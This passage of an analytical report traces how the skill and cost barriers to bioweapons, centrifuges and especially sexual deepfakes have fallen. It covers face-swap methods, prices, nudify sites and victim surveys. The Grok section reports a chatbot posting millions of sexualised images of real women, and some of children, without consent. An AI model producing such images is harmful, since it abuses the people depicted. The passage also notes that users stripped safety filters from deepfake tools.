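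The sociologist Kathleen Vogel interviewed the researchers behind the polio experiment and learned that one of the hardest steps relied on a craft technique. Nothing in the published method suggested that this step would be difficult. Experts disagreed about how difficult the horsepox synthesis was. *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, an analysis from the US National Defense University, says that the work was "not technically trivial" but only demonstrated what people already assumed scientists could do. Drew Endy, one of the founders who had predicted that such abilities would spread, said that the paper contained things he wouldn't know how to do.

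The four syntheses therefore show only when experts first succeeded. Testing whether the skill barrier has fallen since then requires evidence from people with less training.

*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) cites studies of student teams in an annual competition to engineer microbes, who went through many rounds of failed experiments despite guidance from senior scientists. In one team, a student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics. It also describes an amateur group in Manchester that found the hardest part of a routine DNA test was handling tiny amounts of liquid, a technique that had taken its more experienced members weeks to learn.

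That routine test, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), is also the best example of hands-on skill becoming less necessary. Dennis recalls that at first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get PCR to work. Manufacturers later automated most of that skill, and now a laboratory can buy a machine and train people to use it. The amateurs in Manchester therefore didn't need golden hands to run the reaction, but they still had to learn to handle the samples.

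Jefferson and colleagues compare biology to aircraft building, where standard parts have not enabled members of the public to build their own airliners. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because people who want to fly can buy a ticket instead of building an airliner. The barrier in biology remains partly because nobody openly sells finished weapons and many DNA suppliers screen their orders.

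Their paper is also twelve years old. DNA has become cheaper since, although they saw reasons to doubt that it would, and AI models can now answer a novice's questions. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI does not overcome the barrier because new tools require new expertise. She may be right about only some kinds of tacit knowledge. Jefferson and colleagues distinguish know-how that experts could write down but haven't, skills that the body has to learn, and knowledge that a team of specialists holds between them. A chatbot could plausibly supply much of the first kind. It can't practise physical skills for the user, and trials with novices would have to test whether it can replace a team.

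### The centrifuge as a counter-example

In the Second World War, the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its peak, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million. The figures come from the physicist R. Scott Kemp, as quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

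Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, uses the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to argue that nearly all states could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. MIT News' *Rethinking nuclear security efforts* reports that today's controls would not have stopped those earlier programmes. Secret centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, so Kemp thinks governments may have to concentrate on why states want the bomb rather than on what they can buy.

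If Kemp is right, governments spent decades protecting a barrier that had largely disappeared. Anyone who judged the difficulty of enrichment by Oak Ridge would have badly overestimated it, because a different method needed a tiny fraction of the people. Forecasts based on the price of colour copiers failed in the same way when cheap ink-jet printers arrived.

His argument can still be right if tacit knowledge mattered. Engineers in each country may have had to work out a good deal for themselves, but a few dozen competent people could do it. His argument also covers only states, which can employ engineers for years without fear of the police, and only one stage of making a bomb. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted, but when it was defeated in 1991 it still had not solved all the problems of producing the material or designing the weapon.

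### Which skill barriers last

These cases suggest four features of a durable skill barrier: the work is physical, feedback is slow or ambiguous, mistakes endanger the person making them, and nobody sells the finished product. The table compares several weapons and the main kinds of generative AI misuse on these features.

| Task | Physical work | Slow or ambiguous feedback | Danger to the operator | Finished product hard to buy |
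|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapon design and assembly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uranium centrifuges | Yes | Less so | Some | Yes |
| Fake images | No | No | No | No |
| Cloned voices | No | No | No | No |
| Attack code | No | Sometimes | No | No |

How long a skill barrier lasts may depend most on how much people can learn from failed attempts. Building a centrifuge is physical work, and export controls make the machines hard to buy, yet small teams overcame the barrier. Aum's chemists made sarin even though it was dangerous to make and not for sale. Metals and chemicals behave predictably, so a trained person can usually find out what went wrong and correct it. Living organisms change as people handle them, and a failed experiment may give no clue to the cause. This explanation is only a guess because there are so few cases, all of which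 involved either a state or an unusually rich cult.

Image and voice generation have none of the four features. Users can see or hear at once whether a fake is good enough, and they can try again for a few cents. Making a convincing face swap took tacit skill at first, which is what Riparbelli meant by "artistry" in 2020. But programmers could build that skill into a product, as manufacturers did with PCR, and film-makers, advertisers and hobbyists gave them lawful reasons to do so. Finished biological weapons have no comparable lawful market.

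Code is a mixed case because a programmer can run attack software on a test machine and learn within seconds whether it works, but breaking into a live network is harder to practise. The attacker may not know why a step failed, and a clumsy attempt can alert the defenders. The need for some tacit skill should therefore last longest in extended attacks on unfamiliar systems, particularly industrial equipment that an attacker can't buy and test at home.

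Using AI-generated biological designs takes hands-on skill, as the weapons programmes did, because the laboratory work begins only once the design is finished. Most of the AI-generated virus genomes that researchers tested in 2026 failed, and the researchers could find out which ones worked only by having the DNA made and trying each one.

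## What it has taken to make a face swap, 2017 to 2026

In late 2017, making a face swap took hundreds of photographs, a good graphics card and a lot of patience. By late 2023, some programs could do it with one photograph and one click, but they mostly made crude fakes, and a convincing one still took an expert. The barriers to making convincing swaps fell years after the barriers to making crude ones.

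### One encoder and two decoders

The method that spread from Reddit uses an autoencoder, made of two neural networks joined end to end. The encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. *Cyber-security implications of deepfakes* (Gerardi, Walters and James, 2020) explains how adding a second decoder makes a face swap possible.

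Call the person whose face will be added A, and the person in the original footage B. The software trains one encoder, E, on pictures of both people, and a separate decoder for each of them, D_A and D_B. It adjusts all three networks until the decoders reproduce the pictures well:

D_A(E(a)) ≈ a and D_B(E(b)) ≈ b

Here a is any picture of A and b is any picture of B. Because both people share the same encoder, its output represents what their pictures have in common, such as expression, lighting and the angle of the head. Each decoder adds one person's features. To make the swap, the software encodes a frame of B and decodes it with A's decoder. The result, D_A(E(b)), is A's face with B's expression.

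In a generative adversarial network, one network makes fakes and another tries to spot them. Gerardi and colleagues say that face-swap programs seldom relied on these networks, because their training tends to collapse. Some programs added one late in the process to sharpen the picture. Popular accounts nonetheless often credit deepfakes to these networks.

Most of the effort came from the decoders. D_A can draw only A, so every new face needed a new set of pictures and more training. In *An Introduction to DeepFakes*, an early tutorial, Zucconi wrote that each pair of people required hundreds or even thousands of pictures and several hours of training. The finished model worked on any footage of the same pair, so a second video of them took much less work than the first.

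The need for so many pictures protected most people for a while, because private individuals usually haven't left hours of footage from every angle, as film stars have. Gerardi and colleagues thought a shortage of pictures was the most effective protection against a deepfake.

Making a face swap also took a good deal of manual work. Before training, the software cut the face out of every frame, and the user had to correct its mistakes and delete bad pictures. After training, the software pasted the new face into the footage, which is the step where Zucconi says most programs went wrong. It handled each frame separately, so the video could flicker. Gerardi and colleagues produced faces with two sets of eyebrows, and glasses that looked tattooed on.

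### Models that work on any face

Developers could train one model on many people and share it, so that users didn't have to train their own. Nirkin, Keller and Hassner described such a model in *FSGAN* (2019). They trained most of it in two days on eight data-centre graphics cards (384 card-hours). One of those cards could then swap about ten frames a second, so a 30-second clip at 30 frames a second would take a minute and a half. The older method needed hours of training before it produced a usable frame.

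FSGAN's convenience came with some loss of quality. In Nirkin and colleagues' tests, it kept the likeness about as well as the Reddit method did and followed the angle of the head more closely, with an average error of 2.5 degrees instead of 4. But the tests compared FSGAN with a standard collection of fakes that, according to *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), came from badly trained, low-resolution models. The Decoder, a technology news site, judged FSGAN's swaps to be worse than carefully trained ones.

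DeepFaceLab, a free program first released in 2018, trains a new model for each pair of faces. Serious users preferred it for years after FSGAN came out, because it took longer but produced a better picture than a ready-made model such as FSGAN.

Ready-made models reached ordinary people in several forms. In 2019 Zao, a Chinese phone app, let users put their own faces on film characters. Such apps offered a fixed choice of clips, so they were of little use for showing a particular person doing a particular thing. In 2021 the developer of DeepFaceLab demonstrated DeepFaceLive, which swapped faces during live video. It came with models already trained for some faces but needed a fast gaming computer.

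Programs that work from a single photo removed the need for a picture collection. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, looked at the software that members of a large deepfake forum were recommending by late 2023. Of 141 code repositories, 17 held programs designed for very few pictures, and some of these were described as needing only one. Several of the original developers had built in filters against sexual content, but forum members had removed or bypassed many of those filters.

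Hosted services then removed the need for a good computer. In *You can now create deepfake videos in the safety and comfort*, Arzheimer describes using a free trial of one. He talked to a webcam for about two minutes, then spent about ten more uploading the footage, typing a script and producing the video. The voice sounded slightly robotic. WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* reports on a professor who made a talking double of himself. In his own account, *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself* on One Useful Thing, he says the voice cost $5.

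These services animated customers from their own footage, which is easier than swapping a face. Sora 2, a free app that OpenAI released in 2025, took almost no skill to use and could place its user in almost any scene. Users first had to record themselves reading numbers aloud and turning their heads, according to The Iowa Source's *It's Easier Than Ever to Make Your Own Deepfakes with Sora 2*. That step limited access by making it harder to enrol somebody else.

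| Date | What became available | What the user still had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Reddit forum for face-swap videos | Programming skill, hundreds of pictures, a graphics card |
| January 2018 | FakeApp, the first desktop program | Pictures, a graphics card, hours of training |
| 2018 | DeepFaceLab | The same, with more control over the result |
| 2019 | Phone apps such as Zao | A picture of the user; the app supplied the clips |
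| August 2019 | FSGAN, with no training for each person | Ability to run research code, a powerful card |
| 2021 | DeepFaceLive, with some faces already trained | A gaming computer |
| By late 2023 | Single-photo programs | One photograph, a computer, some setting up |
| 2023 | Hosted video doubles | Two minutes of footage, a few dollars |

The start dates of hosted services are the hardest to establish. The 2023 row relies on a reporter's own test rather than on the nudify sites' claims that they started earlier.

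### What people spent on it

The reporters who gave up after a weekend in 2018 worked for Poynter, an American journalism institute. Poynter (2019) still called deepfakes "pretty hard to make", because extracting enough pictures for a believable one took several days and a lot of server space.

Lee got further in December 2019, when he replaced Mark Zuckerberg's face with that of Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He had no experience of deepfakes, but he was a technology reporter with a $1,000 computing budget. According to the Daily Dot (2019), he began with nine minutes of footage of Data and seven of Zuckerberg, and kept 2,598 and 2,224 pictures after deleting the bad ones. The training then ran for a week on four rented graphics cards, a total of 672 card-hours at about 82 cents each.

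The computing needed for a face swap depended mostly on how good the result had to be. When Petrov and colleagues compared DeepFaceLab with other programs, they used its quickest setting, which produces a face only 96 pixels wide, and limited training to about three hours on one consumer card. At the rate Lee paid, that would cost around $2.50. This is a rough figure because Lee used a different card, but the computing for a very crude swap was evidently already cheap by 2020.

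The Tom Cruise videos that appeared on TikTok in early 2021 were at the other extreme. Helmus (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, a paper for the American think tank RAND, reports that training took two months on two graphics cards costing at least $5,795 each. The makers also needed many hours of real footage of Cruise, as well as an actor who could imitate him, and they checked the finished video frame by frame.

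| Attempt | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaceLab quick test, 2020 | About 3 card-hours | A face 96 pixels wide |
| Lee, 2019 | 672 card-hours | Recognisable, with visible flaws |
| Tom Cruise videos, 2021 | About 2,900 card-hours | Hard to spot without looking closely |

The Cruise videos used about four times as many card-hours as Lee's, on more powerful cards, but that computing would have cost only a few thousand dollars. The skill was much harder to find. The best free software was open to everybody, but few people could use it as well as Chris Umé, the visual effects specialist behind the videos. Umé co-wrote the DeepFaceLab paper, and he told reporters that each video took him several weeks.

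### What a commissioned fake cost

People who couldn't make a face-swap video themselves could pay someone to make one. Han and colleagues collected the public posts on MrDeepFakes, then the largest forum for celebrity sexual deepfakes, in the autumn and winter of 2023. They found 58 posts that gave a price for a video, with an average of $87.50. About a third of the prices were $100 or more, and an eighth were $200 or more.

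The cheapest offer was $1 for a one-minute video of a simple scene, ready in half an hour. The highest figure, $1,500, came from a moderator who guessed that a buyer might pay up to that much for a film-effects student to make a scene the moderator thought AI couldn't. If the average includes that guess, the other prices averaged a little over $60. Either way, the market price is uncertain because buyers and sellers did most of their bargaining in private.

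Sellers charged mainly for skill. A video's price correlated only weakly with its length (0.29), although longer videos take more computing to convert. Buyers offered more for awkward camera angles or several faces, and for men, because forum members had mostly collected pictures of women.

Those collections made it easier to fake anyone already in them. Forum guides recommended 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of a face. Assembling so many is tedious, yet only two of 711 discussion threads about sharing picture sets involved payment. But only 8% of the 326 threads asking for a set of someone new received a link to one.

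A private person could still become a target. One buyer asked for a video of someone described as the buyer's partner, and later wrote that a seller had delivered good work within a week from a few photographs. This is only one customer's claim, but it suggests that by 2023 a skilled seller could make a video without thousands of pictures.

One moderator warned that nobody charging $10 to $50 could deliver a good video, but the moderator also sold videos and so had a reason to disparage cheaper rivals. Han and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the market had split between expensive custom work and cheap fakes that were quick and poor, and software was taking over the cheap work.

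### From $552 to a dollar

Lee paid his $552 about 6.4 years before the 2026 survey of nudify sites that found fakes for as little as a dollar an image. If both prices were for the same thing, the yearly fall would be

552^(1/6.4) ≈ 2.7

A 2.7-fold fall each year is faster than the 1.5-fold fall in the cost of copying banknotes and slower than the 5- to 13-fold fall in the cost of running language models, though the 2.7-fold figure is a rough indication at best.

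The main problem with this comparison is that Lee's $552 paid for a video, while the dollar pays for one still image. A 30-second video at 24 frames a second has 720 frames, so $552 would come to 77 cents a frame. By that measure, the price of an image has not fallen. Counting frames is unfair to Lee's method, because nearly all of the money went on training and extra frames would have cost little, but it shows how much the answer depends on the unit.

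Quality changed too, and Lee could have spent much less on a worse picture. He also did the work himself, and the starting price leaves out his labor. If he worked 20 hours and his time was worth $25 an hour, the starting price would be $1,052 and the price would have fallen about 3-fold a year. The dollar covers everything, including the website's profit.

Comparing his video with the commissioned videos avoids the problem of stills, though not the others:

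| End point | Time since Lee's video | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fake nude image, $1 | 6.4 years | 2.7-fold |
| Average commissioned video, $87.50 | About 4 years | 1.6-fold |
| Cheapest commissioned video, $1 | About 4 years | About 5-fold |

The forum's posts had built up over several years, so its prices date from late 2023 at the latest. If the dollar offer was older, the fall was steeper. The average price fell more slowly because it still covered hours of skilled work, which software doesn't make cheaper until it replaces the person doing it.

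### When a novice could make a crude one

In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023), Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues gave 39 university students two hours to make a video in which a member of the research team appeared to speak a sentence he had never said. The students had three hours of footage of him and a short clip of someone else speaking the sentence, and they could use any tool they found. Nine of them (23%) produced a fake with both picture and sound, and half produced neither.

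The researchers later invited the same students to try again with two free programs and tutorials. Both programs ran on Google Colab, a service that provides computing over the internet, so nobody needed a good computer. This time 17 of 29 succeeded, or 59%. The students had already practised, and the ten who didn't return may have been the weaker ones. But even if all ten had returned and failed, the success rate would have been 44%, nearly twice the original one. Finding the right tool and getting it to run, which a packaged product does for the user, had evidently been a large part of the difficulty.

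These students had all taken at least an introductory course in computing or visual effects, and the researchers gave them pointers when they got stuck. An untrained person working alone would probably have done worse with the same tools. The task was also closer to dubbing than to face swapping.

The skill barrier to a crude face swap fell in stages. From 2019, anyone could use a phone app to put their own face into a clip the app supplied. Putting a chosen person's face into chosen footage still took some technical ability until around 2023, when programs that needed only one photo and hosted services spread.

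The compute barrier to a crude swap had disappeared earlier. In 2019 a forum member wrote that Google's free Colab service did in an hour what took a day on his own graphics card. Google banned deepfake training on the free service in May 2022, but by then some models needed no training by the user.

### When a novice could make a convincing one

People often disagree about whether a fake is convincing. Lee called his own video "fairly convincing", though he admitted it had artefacts around the edges of the face. The Daily Dot called the same video "far from convincing". Unless somebody has tested the fakes on viewers, the date when the barrier to making convincing fakes fell is therefore less certain than the date for crude ones.

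Mehta and colleagues showed their students' work to five examiners, who rejected every one of the finished fakes. In the first round, only about a quarter of the videos had a face that looked like Kevin, and none of the voices was close to his. The second-round videos were more convincing. With the sound off, the examiners saw no distortion, and they noticed that the lips were slightly out of sync only when they looked very carefully. They also knew that the videos might be fake, so someone scrolling past on a phone would have missed more.

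In 2020, Gerardi and colleagues taught themselves face swapping from scratch and tried to put a security company's technical director into a scene from *Casino Royale*. Their videos were still blurry after 200,000 rounds of training on a graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. A 12-gigabyte card did far better, and they thought it might be enough for a realistic video of ordinary internet quality. But they blamed their own mistakes more than their equipment. The programs had dozens of settings and little documentation, so they had to learn from other users' comments.

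In March 2022, Fortune thought that only a few dozen people could make a truly convincing deepfake, because it took the right data, the right length of training and a lot of manual editing. That July, Helmus also considered high-quality video out of reach for amateurs. In late 2023, forum members still held this view, at least for difficult scenes. The single-photo programs could handle simple footage well but struggled with complicated scenes. The makers of one such program admitted on the forum that side views and partly hidden faces were a big challenge for every method.

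In January 2025, Popa, Pallath and colleagues used cheap, easy-to-use tools to make deepfakes they considered realistic (*Deepfake Technology Unveiled*, 2025). In June 2026, the team at Utah Valley University made a convincing deepfake on students' laptops within days. Neither project tested complete novices, and a university team has help that a person at home lacks. Even so, the two results suggest that the barrier was falling for easy footage by 2025 or 2026.

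The lifetimes below run from November 2017, when the Reddit forum opened.

| Barrier | Crude swap | Convincing swap, easy footage |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | About 2 years for an app's own clips; about 6 years for a chosen person and scene | At least 7 to 8½ years |
| Compute | About 2 years | 6 to 8½ years |

The estimate of how long the compute barrier to convincing swaps lasted is a range because it depends on what equipment a person is assumed to have. The lower figure is six years, because by late 2023 forum moderators recommended a mid-range or second-hand gaming card with 11 or 12 gigabytes of memory, and somebody without one could commission a video for less than $100, computing included. The higher figure is for a person who has only an ordinary laptop. Commissioning also shortens the estimate for the skill barrier to about six years, if $87.50 counts as cheap and the buyer chose a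 good seller.

For sexual deepfakes, the left-hand column matters more. Han and colleagues point to research showing that viewers often know such videos are fake and don't care, and that the harm to the person depicted doesn't depend on realism. A fraudster on a video call does have to convince someone, but needs only a face that looks straight into a camera and talks, which is the easiest kind of footage to fake. Gerardi and colleagues singled out recorded interviews and speeches as ideal material for such fakes.

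## How widely face-swap and nudify tools spread

By the summer of 2019, making a crude fake nude took no skill. In June, DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds, went on sale. Its creators withdrew it within days, after a critical article brought more traffic than their servers could handle, according to *The State of Deepfakes*, a report by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) for the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace. Copies were already circulating, and two new websites soon offered an allegedly improved version from $1 a photo, which is also roughly the starting price in 2026.

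The skill barrier to this kind of fake had therefore lasted less than two years, but most of the spread came later. DeepNude had about 95,000 active users in June 2019. By early 2026, nudify websites had some 40 million visitors a month, a very large increase even though visitors are a looser measure than active users. Better pictures explain part of the increase, and much of the rest depended on how people came across the tools.

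### Counts of videos, models and websites

Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, 84% more than the 7,964 it had found in December 2018. About 96% were pornographic. Its researchers searched Google for dedicated deepfake sites, followed links from forums, and searched for "deepfake" on the ten most popular pornography sites. They missed videos in private collections and didn't count still images, such as those DeepNude produced. A single forum, MrDeepFakes, held 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023 (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times, 2026).

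People have also shared models that can produce any number of pictures of one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024.

Four-fifths of these models were LoRA add-ons. Many makers said they had used as few as 20 pictures, whereas guides on MrDeepFakes had recommended at least 3,000 for a face swap. According to one tutorial, a model could be made in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Few people own such a card, so compute was still some barrier to making a model, but thousands of people could download a model that one person had made.

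Hawkins and colleagues also labelled by hand a smaller set of 2,083 models from Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, and found that 96% of models of real people depicted women. It is less clear how many of the models were for sexual use. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but they had a reason to avoid such tags because the site's rules forbade sexual pictures of real people. Nobody can repeat the count on the same terms because Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, according to a news report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

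Three studies counted websites that make the fakes for customers. In 2023 the research company Graphika found that 34 providers had over 24 million visitors in a month. In 2025 the researcher Santiago Lakatos led a review for the publication Indicator that covered 85 sites. Press reports put their combined audience at 18.5 million a month. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites in March 2026.

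| Year | Who counted | Sites | Visitors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Graphika | 34 | 24 million |
| 2025 | Indicator | 85 | 18.5 million |
| 2026 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 181 | 40.1 million |

Bots on the messaging app Telegram, which have drawn attention since 2020, are harder to count. The Institute's researchers, who could see only public channels, found at least 36 bots that make fake nudes. They also found two channels for sharing the images, with around 74,000 members each.

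### Why the totals do not show a trend

The researchers chose their sites differently, so the table's apparent drop in audience of about a quarter between 2023 and 2025, and the more than doubling that follows, are probably not real. The Institute's list includes face-swap sites and general picture editors that lack safeguards against sexual use, as well as sites that advertise undressing.

Estimates of traffic to nudify sites can differ several times over depending on which sites are counted. Indicator (2025) reported that ten of the top sites had more than 10 million combined visits in October 2025. The ten busiest sites on the Institute's list had 161 million visits in the three months from December, or about 54 million a month. Traffic is unlikely to have risen fivefold in two months, so the two lists probably contain largely different sites.

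The figures also use different units. A visit is one session, and one person can make dozens in a month. The Institute's 40.1 million adds up each site's unique visitors, so someone who tried three sites counts three times. The visitor counts are estimates from SimilarWeb, a traffic-analysis company, which had no data for 21 of the 181 sites. Civitai downloads don't measure use, because someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make thousands of pictures with it.

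Even the number of sites is a doubtful measure. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) puts the number of nudify programs at nearly 200, citing sources from 2022 and 2023. Compared with that figure, the Institute's 181 sites would suggest no growth. The Institute also examined 28 of its sites closely and found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator, so there are fewer businesses than websites.

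Only repeated counts of the same thing by the same people can be safely compared. The number of videos Deeptrace found nearly doubled in seven months. Civitai received its first "Celebrity" model in November 2022 and almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux, a better open-weight image model, came out. Traffic to the ten sites Indicator tracked grew only 4% in the six months to October 2025. One site roughly doubled its traffic over about the same period, so some of the others must have lost visitors. Growth was very fast at first, but by 2025 the established sites seem to have been competing for a fairly stable audience.

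### From celebrities to classmates

The clearest sign that the barriers had fallen is that fakes increasingly show people who aren't celebrities. In the pornographic videos that Deeptrace analysed in 2019, 99% of the subjects worked in entertainment. In early 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang collected 41 days of posts from a part of the forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual fakes (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). Of the 24,105 fakes they identified, 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies.

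That contrast exaggerates the change, partly because earlier researchers had concentrated on forums such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only fakes of celebrities, while 4chan had no such limit. The software that sorted celebrities from other people was also wrong about one time in eight. Still, these figures imply that one part of one forum produced more than 13,000 fakes of private people in six weeks. A shortage of pictures no longer protected people who weren't famous.

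Indicator dates the change to 2023, when girls in at least nine countries found out that boys at their schools had turned their photographs into nudes. DeepNude could do this in 2019, at lower quality, so the technology was available about four years before such cases became widely known.

### How the sites find customers

A typical nudify site gives new visitors one to five free pictures before charging. Someone who wants only one picture therefore pays nothing, and teenagers without a bank card can use the site. Of the 163 sites the Institute could reach from Britain, two checked users' ages, 61 only required visitors to click a button confirming they were adults, and 100 did neither.

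Many sites also pay affiliates to bring in customers. One says it has paid more than $2.6 million in commission, at rates of up to 40% of each sale. If that is true, its affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales, but the site has a reason to exaggerate because it is recruiting affiliates. Smaller promoters earn free credits, and the Institute found TikTok users who said they earned some for each video they posted about a tool.

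Advertising is the most visible part of the business. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms during 2025. On X, about 45,000 accounts, most of them probably automated, promoted a single service, according to Graphika research that the Institute cites. Yet the Institute's traffic data suggest that advertising brought in few of the visitors to the ten busiest sites:

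| How visitors arrived | Share of visits, December 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Typed the address or used a bookmark | 52.5% |
| Search engine, unpaid results | 25% |
| Link on another website | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

The direct visits probably include many returning customers, some of whom first came through an advertisement, so the last two rows understate the effect of promotion. But search engines also matter a great deal. A plain search on Google, Bing or Yahoo returned links to nudify apps on the first page, often through articles listing the "best" ones. Some of these articles were on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Six leading chatbots refused when the Institute's researchers asked them for the same list.

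The operators didn't need much skill either, because ordinary companies supply most of what a website requires. Lakatos found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The Institute found that 104 of its 181 sites used Cloudflare, and says that such suppliers may not know what they are supporting. Taking payment requires more effort, and some sites show a familiar card checkout but pass the money through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes it harder for card companies to cut them off. In a later Graphika report, *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Patane (2026) describes profit as central to the industry and says its services adapt to regulation and moderation.

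Profit explains much less of the free supply. Users tipped a total of roughly $1,500 for the "Celebrity" models on Civitai. On 4chan, volunteers whom other users call "wizards" make fakes for strangers for free. A few volunteers do a large share of the work. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the uploaders had shared only one. The busiest producer that Cui and colleagues identified had made 780 fakes.

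### Grok, December 2025 and January 2026

At the end of 2025, people on the social network X no longer had to seek out nudify websites or forums. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X and answers users who mention it. The Independent reports that on 29 December X introduced a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and many requests followed. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a few words, and Grok would post the altered version publicly underneath.

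Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, a 14-fold rise. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify pictures as sexual or not, and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

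The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that there were three million sexualised Grok images over 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sampling error for that share is less than one percentage point. The two estimates differ mainly because the Center also counted images of men and children and covered two more days.

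A third analysis supports the lower figure for women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in underwear, swimwear or similar in 53% of them. Women made up 81% of that group, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the 41% in the New York Times analysis.

The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

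Estimates made during the surge varied much more widely. On 31 December, the detection company Copyleaks saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, a figure Indicator reported as conservative. The Center's total works out at 190 a minute. Copyleaks counted only the images it could observe, so an early count like this can be too low by a factor of a hundred or more.

Most of these pictures were also milder than those from nudify sites, showing bikinis rather than nudity. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not check whether the people in them had consented. Consent seems unlikely in most cases, since 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were under somebody else's post, and Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6% of the images. The public setting added to the harm because the woman pictured and her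 followers could see the result.

The barrier fell that week because a company had put a free, easy-to-use version of the tool inside a huge social network, and its owner drew attention to it. Grok had been in the news for digitally undressing women on X since May 2025, according to another report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. Computing did not become cheaper that week, nor did skill become easier to acquire, so cost trends would not have predicted the date.

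The company could also restore part of the barrier. On 8 January, X let only paying users generate images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Lawfare criticised it for charging for the feature instead of switching it off until it was safe. The new limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website. People also kept making requests. The Institute found over 33,000 posts in February asking Grok to change a woman's appearance or clothes, and over 15,000 in March, when Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

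### What victims report

Victim surveys come closest to measuring harm, because respondents report what has happened to them. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-protection charity Thorn, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024. Among the 13- to 17-year-olds, 6% said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them, and 10% knew a victim. That age group had about 770 respondents, so the 6% represents fewer than 50 teenagers, and the true rate could easily be 4% or 8%.

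UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports a study in 11 countries, carried out with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT. The study estimated that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes in the past year, including one child in 25 in some of the countries. Lakatos cites a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one young person in five said they had been targeted in this way while under 18. For a broader population, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said someone had made such images of them.

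| Survey | Period asked about | Share who reported being victims |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn, US, ages 13 to 17 | Ever | 6% |
| UNICEF and partners, children | Past year | 4% in the worst-affected countries |
| Save the Children, Spain, young people | Before turning 18 | About 20% |
| Ten-country survey | Ever | 2.2% |

These results don't show whether victimisation has risen along with the number of tools, because nobody has published a survey that asks similar people the same question over several years. The closest available comparison is between two Thorn surveys. In the earlier one, described in The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024), 11% of American students knew of friends or classmates who had made AI nudes of other students. In the later one, from the autumn of 2024, 10% of teenagers knew a victim. These similar figures don't establish that victimisation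 stayed flat, because the earlier figure counts students who knew a maker rather than a victim, and another 10% of students in that survey declined to answer.

Better evidence may come from Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), which added questions on deepfake nudes to a survey that the charity repeats every year. The respondents are volunteers from an online panel, so Thorn treats differences between years only as a sign of the direction of change. The interviews ended on 1 December 2025, four weeks before the surge on X, so the answers are a useful baseline if Thorn asks the same questions again.

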